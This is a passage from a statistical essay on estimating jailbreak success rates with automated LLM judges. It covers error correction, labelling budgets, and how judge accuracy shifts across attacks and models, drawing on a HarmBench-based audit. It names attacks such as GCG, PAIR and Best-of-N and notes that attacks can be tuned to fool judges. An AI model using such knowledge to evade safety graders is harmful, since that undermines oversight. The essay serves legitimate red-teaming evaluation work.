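For the running example, κ is 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, so the rule gives about 52 true successes and 148 true failures for 200 labels. With unlimited machine grading, the half-width is then 0.065, compared with 0.076 for an equal split and 0.064 for a simple random draw with 40 successes and 160 failures. The rule does slightly worse than the random draw because its derivation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are close to 1, which would make the judged rate p close to the true rate θ. Here p is 0.30 and θ is 0.20. Replacing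 p with the corrected estimate of θ would put about 34 successes in the sample, close to the exact optimum of 35.

Ten responses per group also give a rough estimate of κ. If the judge identifies all ten successes and mislabels two of the ten failures, κ is 3 and the rule requires 40 successes. If it identifies eight successes and mislabels one failure, κ is 0.67 and the rule requires 69.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows a response's true status until someone grades it by hand. At a true rate of 20%, finding ten successes takes about 50 random labels, and at 1% it takes about 1,000. Looking only among responses the judge marked as successes would make the measured sensitivity 100%. The rule suits a team that already has a labelled set. For a new test, dividing the labels by judge verdict is easier because the team knows every verdict in advance.

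### Splitting a budget

Machine grading isn't entirely free, since the team also has to generate each response. Suppose that one human label costs R times as much as generating and judging one response. Tenenbein worked out the best division of a budget in 1970, and Erdem (1984), in *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, restates it as the share of machine-graded responses that people should also grade:

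m/N = √[(1 − K)/(K × R)]

If the formula gives more than 1, human graders should grade every response. Because of the square root, a hundredfold rise in the relative cost of human labels cuts the share graded by hand only tenfold. For the running example's judge, that share is 37% when R is 10, 12% when R is 100 and 4% when R is 1,000. The 10% share used in the example is the best choice when R is about 133.

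Suppose the budget is $500, a human label costs $2 and a machine-graded response costs $0.02. The rule gives about 230 human labels and 1,990 machine-graded responses, with a half-width of 0.041. Spending everything on 250 human labels gives a half-width of 0.050, ignoring the cost of generating the responses. The exact division matters little, since 200 human labels and 5,000 machine-graded responses also cost $500 and give a half-width of 0.043.

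The judge must be cheap enough to justify its share of the money. Comparing the best double-graded design with human labels alone gives a break-even cost ratio of

R = [1 + √(1 − K)]/[1 − √(1 − K)].

This is about 7 for the running example's judge, 3 for the better judge and 28 for the MLCommons judge. If a human label costs less than that multiple of the cost of a machine-graded response, the team should spend the whole budget on human grading.

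*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) derives a similar square-root rule for prediction-powered intervals. The rule divides the variance of the judge's verdict by the variance of the difference between the human label and the verdict, multiplies the result by R, and takes the square root to get the number of machine-only responses per human label. In the running example, the variances are 0.21 and 0.13, so the rule gives about 13 machine-only responses per label when R is 100. The paper estimates the two variances from a pilot and then divides the remaining budget.

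Erdem proposes adding a third grader of intermediate cost and accuracy. A jailbreak team could run a keyword rule on every response, a prompted language model on some of them and people on fewer still. In one of Erdem's examples, the middle grader costs 10 times as much as the cheapest, and the true classification costs 50 times as much as the cheapest. Adding the third grader cuts the variance by 12% compared with double sampling on the same budget when the cheapest grader has a K of 0.39, but raises it by 6% when that K is 0.17. The calculation assumes the two fallible graders err independently, which is doubtful for two automated judges.

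### When human grading alone does better

Even with unlimited machine grading, the Rogan–Gladen estimator beats using the same human labels alone only if K is above one half. None of the judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition. At a true rate of 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has K = J², so J must be above 0.707, and sensitivity and specificity must each be at least 0.854. At other true rates, the judge has to be even better.

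| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | None |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

The running example's judge meets the condition for true rates between 29% and 77%, which excludes its actual rate of 20%.

A judge that fails this condition can still be useful, because the condition applies only to the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Human labels alone have a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m. Subtracting Tenenbein's variance leaves

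θ(1 − θ) × K × (1/m − 1/N),

which is never negative, since N is at least as large as m. In large samples, an efficient estimator therefore does at least as well as the same human labels alone, however poor the judge. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 and a true rate of 50%, Rogan–Gladen needs 78% more labels than human grading alone, while Tenenbein's estimator needs 36% fewer.

In a small sample, however, the team must estimate the share of true successes within each verdict from the same few labels, and a weak judge may add less precision than this estimation takes away. Human grading alone is then simpler and about as precise, as it was in the Chatbot Arena tests by Chen and colleagues. It is also better when machine grading costs more than the break-even ratio allows.

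### When successes are rare

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. If people grade 300 random responses, they will find about three true successes, and there is a 5% chance that they find none. With three true successes, the estimated sensitivity can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Using the judge's verdicts to choose which responses to grade by hand seems to solve the problem of too many human labels. For a half-width of 0.5 percentage points, human labels alone require 1,522 responses, and Tenenbein's estimator with a random draw requires 1,105. Neyman allocation reduces this to 305, with about 92 judged successes and 213 judged failures.

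That last figure is misleading. Only about one in a thousand judged failures is a missed success, so a sample of 213 has an 80% chance of containing none. The formula would then give a half-width of about 0.3 points, although by the rule of three up to 1.4% of the judged failures could be missed successes. Even with no missed successes in a sample of 300, the rate could still be about 1%, as high as the entire success rate the team set out to measure.

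Several remedies are available, and each has a limit.

- The team can check every judged success. In 10,000 responses, there would be about 288, of which 90 would be real. This gives a firm lower limit of 0.9% for the success rate on those responses, but no information about misses.
- It can check far more judged failures. About 3,000 without a miss are needed to bring the bound down to 0.1%, which is close to grading the test by hand.
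- It can use a second, more suspicious judge to sort the judged failures. Suppose this judge flags 5% of them and the flagged group contains 8 of the 10 misses. People would find those 8 by grading about 490 responses. But 300 clean responses from the unflagged group would still allow misses equal to about 0.9% of the whole test.
- It can measure sensitivity on a set with many known successes. If the judge catches 90 of 100, dividing the confirmed 0.9% by 0.90 gives 1.0%, and the uncertainty in sensitivity adds only a range of about 0.95% to 1.09%. This works only if the judge misses the rare successes as often as the known ones.

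Successes may also cluster in certain attacks or kinds of harm, and an adaptive design takes more labels wherever the first few include a success. Panahbehagh, Parvardeh and Mohammadi (2018), in *Adaptive two-stage sequential double sampling*, simulated such a design on a rare, clustered population, with a cheap measurement to guide the search. Using both measurements worked well when the accurate one cost ten times as much as the cheap one. At five times the cost, the cheap measurement was worth using only if its correlation with the accurate one was high (0.89). With a correlation of 0.52, spending the whole budget on accurate measurements was better. An adaptive sample needs an estimator that allows for the extra labels in successful groups, because a plain average would overstate the success rate.

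If none of these remedies is feasible, the team should report the confirmed lower limit and the upper bound that its checks of judged failures support. A normal-approximation interval would overstate how precise the evidence is.

### A planning procedure

The example below is a plan for a new interval for the success rate of the running example's attack. The target half-width is 0.03, and a human label costs 100 times as much as a machine-graded response.

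1. **Run a pilot.** The team has people grade 50 judged successes and 50 judged failures, drawn at random from each group, without seeing the verdicts. Suppose they confirm 30 of the judged successes and find one missed success. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group gives shares of 31/52, or 0.60, and 2/52, or 0.04. Without this adjustment, a pilot that found no misses would assign no further labels to judged failures.

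2. **Fix the target half-width.** It should follow from the decision that the result has to support. If the team wants to detect a difference of ten points between two attacks, a half-width of 0.05 for each is too wide for comfort, since the half-width for the difference would be about 0.07.

3. **Choose N and m.** With the pilot's figures, the cost rule and Neyman allocation together give about 370 human labels and 3,355 machine-graded responses. The team already has 2,000 of the responses and 100 of the labels. About 193 labels should go to judged successes and 177 to judged failures, where people can expect to find around five misses.

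4. **Grade and reweight.** The team draws the remaining labels at random within each verdict, combines them with the pilot and weights the two shares by the judged rate over all 3,355 responses. If the true shares are those of the running example, the half-width will be about 0.028. The team should keep to the planned numbers rather than stop as soon as the interval looks narrow enough.

5. **Report the design.** Readers need N, the four counts, the number of responses drawn from each verdict, the weights, the estimator and the interval. They can then check the calculation and see how many missed successes it rests on.

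The pilot is the weakest part of the plan. A random pilot of 100 responses from the running example would contain two missed successes on average, but could easily contain none or four. With the other figures unchanged, a half-width of 0.05 would require a random sample of 111 responses if the pilot found none and 169 if it found four. Planning for a half-width 10% smaller than necessary is a reasonable precaution and requires about 23% more labels.

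Earlier tests can supplement the pilot, particularly when prompts share a template or another source and the team must allow for a design effect. On the programming tasks described earlier, Qiu used the results of ten randomly chosen systems to predict how much the standard deviation would grow if all 40 tasks came from two repositories. The median error was 2%, but errors ranged from −7% to +18% depending on which ten systems were chosen. Predictions from three systems were nearly as good. A team that tests many models with the same prompts could use its own past results to plan in the same way, then recalculate the design effect once it has the new results.

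## When a judge's measured accuracy does not carry over

The corrections described so far need a dual-graded sample drawn at random from the test itself. Human labels are expensive, so a team may prefer to measure its judge once, on one attack and one model, and reuse the result for the next attack, a newer model or a repeat of the test months later. Each correction then depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

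### What each correction assumes

In the invented running example, 60% of the judged successes are real. Suppose the team runs the same attack on a newer model, where it succeeds only 5% of the time, and the judge still has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. Among 2,000 responses there are 100 true successes, and the judge correctly marks 90 of them. It also marks 285 of the 1,900 failures as successes. The judged success rate is therefore 375/2,000, or 18.75%. Precision has dropped from 60% to 90/375, or 24%, even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

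Any correction that reuses the old precision will therefore give the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues list the quantities that must be the same in the dual-graded sample and the new responses for each estimator. The table applies their conditions to the running example, where the dual-graded sample comes from the original test and the new true rate is either 5% or 60%.

| Estimator | What must stay the same | Estimate when the true rate is 5% | Estimate when the true rate is 60% |
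|---|---|---|---|
| Old human labels alone | True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Tenenbein | Share of true successes within each verdict | 13.6% | 37.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | Average difference between label and verdict | 8.8% | 50% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 5% | 60% |

The errors all pull the estimate towards the old rate of 20%. With prediction-powered inference, the estimate moves only J, or 75%, of the way to the new rate. With Tenenbein's estimator, it moves only K, or 43%, of the way, and with PPI++ it moves about as far. If a new safeguard cut the success rate from 20% to 5%, a team using Tenenbein's estimator with old labels would report a cut to about 14%.

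Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They kept the judge's error rates constant and the true rate of the new data at 50%. When they varied the true rate of the dual-graded sample from 25% to 75%, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is right on average, but it can be imprecise. With the 200 old labels, it is 5% plus or minus 7.4 percentage points for the newer model, so the team could not tell whether the attack still works at all.

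### Why sensitivity and specificity change

The Rogan–Gladen estimator assumes that the judge's chance of error depends only on whether the response is a true success, not on which attack or model produced it. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that teams usually run the same judge with the same instructions on both sets of responses. But sensitivity and specificity are averages over many kinds of response, so they can change when a new attack changes the mix.

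Suppose that three quarters of the failures in the running example are plain refusals and the rest are vague answers. The judge wrongly marks 5% of the refusals and 45% of the vague answers as successes, so its average false positive rate is 15%, as before. A second attack also succeeds 20% of the time, but half of its failures are vague answers. The judge's error rate on each kind of response is unchanged, but its average false positive rate rises to 25% and the judged success rate to 38%. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the old specificity then gives an estimate of 31% instead of the true 20%.

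Overall accuracy can hide such a change. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The expected judged rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The table below lists the error rates implied by their figures. Its last two rows show the effect of measuring the judge on one system and using the result to correct both rates.

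| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected judged rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 73% |
| Corrected with B's error rates | 27% | 50% |

The systems are equally safe, yet their judged rates differ by 14 points. Correcting them with one shared set of error rates widens the false gap to 23 points, because the formula divides the difference by J.

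Chouldechova and colleagues also collect evidence that judges' error rates differ in practice. One group found that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive refusals for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. HarmBench reports that measured success rates fell as the target's responses got longer, possibly because judges make different errors on long texts. Other work found that language models favour their own output when they act as judges.

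A judge's accuracy can also differ between attacks. Some judges count invented, useless instructions as successes, and attacks that append strings of odd characters may produce more such responses. Attacks tuned against a judge can also make it err more often. These examples come from models and judges that are now old, so they don't show how large the differences are today. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies report the judge's performance separately for each target and each attack, which they say jailbreak studies rarely do.

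### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how judges perform across attacks, models and kinds of request. Its researchers randomly picked 100 of the 400 requests in the HarmBench test set. They tried these requests on four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, using direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR. A judge from StrongREJECT scored every response, and people labelled only responses it had flagged as harmful.

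The labels ran from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or more counted as a success. Annotators rated compliance regardless of whether the content was correct, so malicious code that would not run could still count as a success. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and obtained 4,272 labels through an annotation company. When they reviewed 90 of the company's assignments, they agreed with its harmful-or-harmless verdict 95% of the time.

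*A Coin Flip for Safety* misstates two figures. Its list of contributions gives 6,442 labels, but the two batches add up to 6,642, the number given in the abstract and the conference listing. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages are swapped, not the counts, because the paper reports that the number of responses falls from level 1 to level 5, so the harmful levels, 3 to 5, can make up at most 60% of the sample.

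So people confirmed only about one in five of the labelled responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. This low precision doesn't prove that the judge does worse on jailbreak responses than on other responses. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, most of which fail, and precision drops when successes are rare. The judge in the running example would have a precision of 22% if between 4% and 5% of attempts succeeded.

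The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on a subset of 2,746 labelled responses. The subset had equal numbers of successes and failures for every pair of attack and model, so random guessing would be 50% accurate on average. On responses to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for Gemma 3 27B. The paper gives the average accuracy of all the judges as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. On a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so these averages correspond to a J of only 0.14 or 0.06.

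A different cutoff would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that JailJudge scored a random success higher than a random failure ranged from 48% for GCG-REINFORCE to 64% for GCG. Guessing would give 50%.

The paper's design supports a narrower conclusion than its claim that judges in adversarial tests perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip". The StrongREJECT judge had already labelled every response in the sample a success. The sample therefore leaves out the successes this judge missed and the ordinary refusals it recognised, so it can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Selecting responses this way also makes the other judges look worse if they tend to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT, which is a form of the verification bias described earlier.

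The size of this effect depends on how much the judges' errors overlap. Suppose that a second judge in the running example has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the value that Hossain and colleagues found for three frontier models on another task. The first judge flags 360 true successes and 240 failures. The second would also flag 344 of those successes and about 150 of those failures. Its accuracy would be about 67% on a balanced sample of flagged responses, compared with 87.5% on a balanced sample of all responses. The audit's accuracy figures are therefore unsuitable for a Rogan–Gladen correction for a whole test, but they show that a second automated judge may be a poor way to confirm what the first one flagged.

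Combining the judges didn't solve the problem either. For several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and still usually wrong. In a separate test, on responses that three judges all got wrong, the fourth judge's accuracy was as low as 17%, compared with the roughly 50% it would have had if its errors were independent.

Several attacks looked much weaker after the researchers corrected for false positives by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The large drop is good evidence that false positives can change a ranking, but the corrected figures are rough. They leave out successes the judge missed, which this sample can't measure. Precision is also measured per response, while the success rate counts a request as broken if the judge flags any response to it. A request with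 five flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with one.

The researchers therefore suggest collecting several flagged responses per request. If each had an independent 22% chance of being a real success, five would include at least one real success 71% of the time. But a judge that misreads a model's typical refusal of a particular request will misread it repeatedly, so the true figure is probably lower unless people check the responses.

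The researchers also offer a reduced benchmark of the 41 requests that judges graded most accurately, with an average accuracy of 70%. Using it would reduce grader error but change the quantity being estimated, because jailbreaks may succeed at a different rate on requests that are easy to grade. Part of the improvement in accuracy is probably due to chance, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement.

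### Sharing one dual-graded sample between models

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler works out how far off the Rogan–Gladen estimate is when a team measures the judge on model B and applies the result to model A. With unlimited data, the bias in A's estimated rate is

[θ × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B) − (1 − θ) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)] / J,

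where θ is A's true rate and J is the judge's Youden's J on model B. In the running example, if the specificity on the new model were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the estimate would be too high by 0.80 × 0.05/0.75, or 5.3 points.

Because J is in the denominator, a mismatch causes a larger error when the judge is weak. The same drop of 0.05 in specificity would add 8.7 points for a judge with a J of 0.46, like the MLCommons judge, and 29 points for one with a J of 0.14.

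Fiedler shows that if the labels come from another model with a different true rate, PPI++ gives an unbiased estimate only when its weight is 1/J. That weight turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen estimator, so switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid dividing by J.

Fiedler proposes estimating J on each model and putting an interval around the difference. If the interval excludes zero, the team should not share the error rates across models. If it includes zero, sharing them may still be unsafe, and Fiedler calls the check a warning signal rather than a test that a study can pass.

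Fiedler tried this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, so a "success" here is a correct answer rather than a jailbreak. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without the final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the reference labels. Fiedler put a random third of the questions in the dual-graded sample and used the judges' error rates on Qwen to correct both models' scores. The table shows Gemma 3's score minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

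| Subject and judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | Difference in J, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.12 (−0.25 to +0.02) |
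| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.03 (−0.14 to +0.08) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it far behind, with intervals that excluded zero, and the check gave a clear warning. In maths, the models were practically tied and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead. For Mistral Large, the bias formula accounts for 5.4 of the 7.3 points by which the correction underestimated Gemma 3's maths score.

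Separate labels for each model removed the false certainty but left other problems. In biology with Mistral Large, the Rogan–Gladen interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ estimated the difference at +14.9 points, using the same total number of labels as the shared correction. That estimate had the right sign but was too high. Three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology missed the true difference. All four used labels from the same random third of the questions, so one unlucky draw could explain most of this.

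The check can also miss a problem because a judge can have the same J on two models but different error rates, as in the example by Chouldechova and colleagues. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would catch this, given enough labels. With 200 dual-graded responses per model and the running example's rates, the confidence interval has a half-width of 0.15 for the difference in J and 0.08 for the difference in specificity. A drop of 0.08 in specificity would bias the estimate by more than 8 points, so even a check that finds no clear difference can miss a serious error.

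The check also requires most of the labelling that sharing error rates between models was meant to avoid. Once a team has labelled enough responses from the new model to compare error rates, it can use those labels directly in Tenenbein's estimator. Fiedler accepts that needing labels from each model removes part of the benefit of sharing, but expects the benefit to come in later tests, after a team has established that its judge is stable across a group of models.

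### Remedies and their cost

The safest remedy is to dual-grade a separate sample for every combination of attack and model. This requires no assumption that the judge's accuracy transfers, but the number of labels grows quickly. Five attacks on four models make 20 combinations. With the running example's judge and true rate, and unlimited machine grading, Tenenbein's estimator needs 141 labels per combination for a half-width of five points, or 2,820 in all. A half-width of ten points needs only about 36 per combination, or 720 in all, but each sample would then contain about seven true successes, too few for the formula to be reliable.

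A team that only wants the average over all the combinations can save most of this work by drawing one random sample from all the responses. The correction is then valid for the average even if the judge's error rates vary, but not for the rate of each combination. In the example by Chouldechova and colleagues, equal numbers of responses from the two systems give a pooled sensitivity of 0.83 and a pooled specificity of 0.77. The corrected average is 50%, as it should be, but applying the same pooled values to each system separately gives 38% for system A and 62% for system B. Ranking models or attacks therefore requires separate labels for each one, at least for the close comparisons.

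Disagreement between two automated judges can help a team decide which attacks to label. In their study of Garak, Erez and colleagues propose replacing or checking the judge only for the kinds of attack where the two often disagree. This finds the worst problems with little effort, but a few labels should still go to the other attacks, since both judges can make the same mistake. Erez and colleagues report that their procedure raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, though they measured accuracy mostly against a third language model rather than against people.

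Partial pooling is a compromise between separate and shared error rates. It uses a hierarchical model, like the one for clusters of related prompts, in which each attack has its own specificity but the specificities vary around a common average. Suppose that the average is 0.85, that the standard deviation between attacks is 0.05, and that the judge was right on 30 of the 40 failures labelled for one attack. The raw specificity for this attack is 0.75. The model gives it a weight of

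0.05²/(0.05² + 0.85 × 0.15/40),

or 0.44, and the estimate becomes 0.85 − 0.44 × 0.10, or about 0.81.

This makes small samples more useful, but it pulls the estimate for an unusual attack towards the average, and the judge is most likely to behave differently on unusual attacks. The team also needs labels from a fair number of attacks to estimate how much the judge's accuracy varies between them. For a new attack without any labels, this variation alone makes the specificity uncertain by about ±0.10, which adds about ±10 points of uncertainty to the estimated success rate in the running example.

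If a team can't get labels for a new attack, it can use a range for each error rate instead of a single value. Suppose the judged rate on the new attack is again 30%, and the team believes that sensitivity is between 0.80 and 0.95 and specificity is between 0.80 and 0.90. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to every combination gives true rates from 13% to 29%. Allowing for sampling error in the judged rate widens the range to about 11% to 31%. This requires no human grading, but the result is only as reliable as the bounds, so the team has to explain how it chose them.

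Shen and colleagues take their bounds from the target's own dual-graded sample and leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work. Their theory still helps explain when error rates borrowed from another task are tolerable. When labels are few, fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values can reduce the total error, because it removes more random variation than it adds bias. With more labels, estimating the error rates freely works better.

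Shen and colleagues also divide responses into groups by the judge's confidence and estimate separate error rates in each. When they used few labels to estimate how often Alpaca-7B gives unsafe responses, grouping reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% compared with the best alternative. Grouping could help with borrowed error rates too. In the earlier example, a team that could automatically sort the failures into refusals and vague answers could reuse the two false positive rates, 5% and 45%, and adjust only the mix. This works if the groups capture what makes responses hard to grade, which the team can't confirm without some new labels.

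A judge's error rates also go out of date. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left proprietary models out of its audit partly because developers often update or withdraw them without notice, and a judge that runs on such a model can change or disappear in the same way. Changing judges takes little work, as Fiedler points out. The team runs the new judge on the responses it has already labelled and recalculates the error rates without any new human grading. It can also rerun its current judge on those responses before each test to see whether the verdicts have changed.

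Changing the target model takes more work, because the old responses no longer represent those the judge will grade. If the true success rate were still 20%, a random sample of 100 responses from the new model would include about 80 failed jailbreaks, enough to estimate specificity to within about 0.08 once they were labelled. This would reveal a large shift in the judge's errors, such as a doubling of the false positive rate from 15% to 30%, but could easily miss a change of five points.
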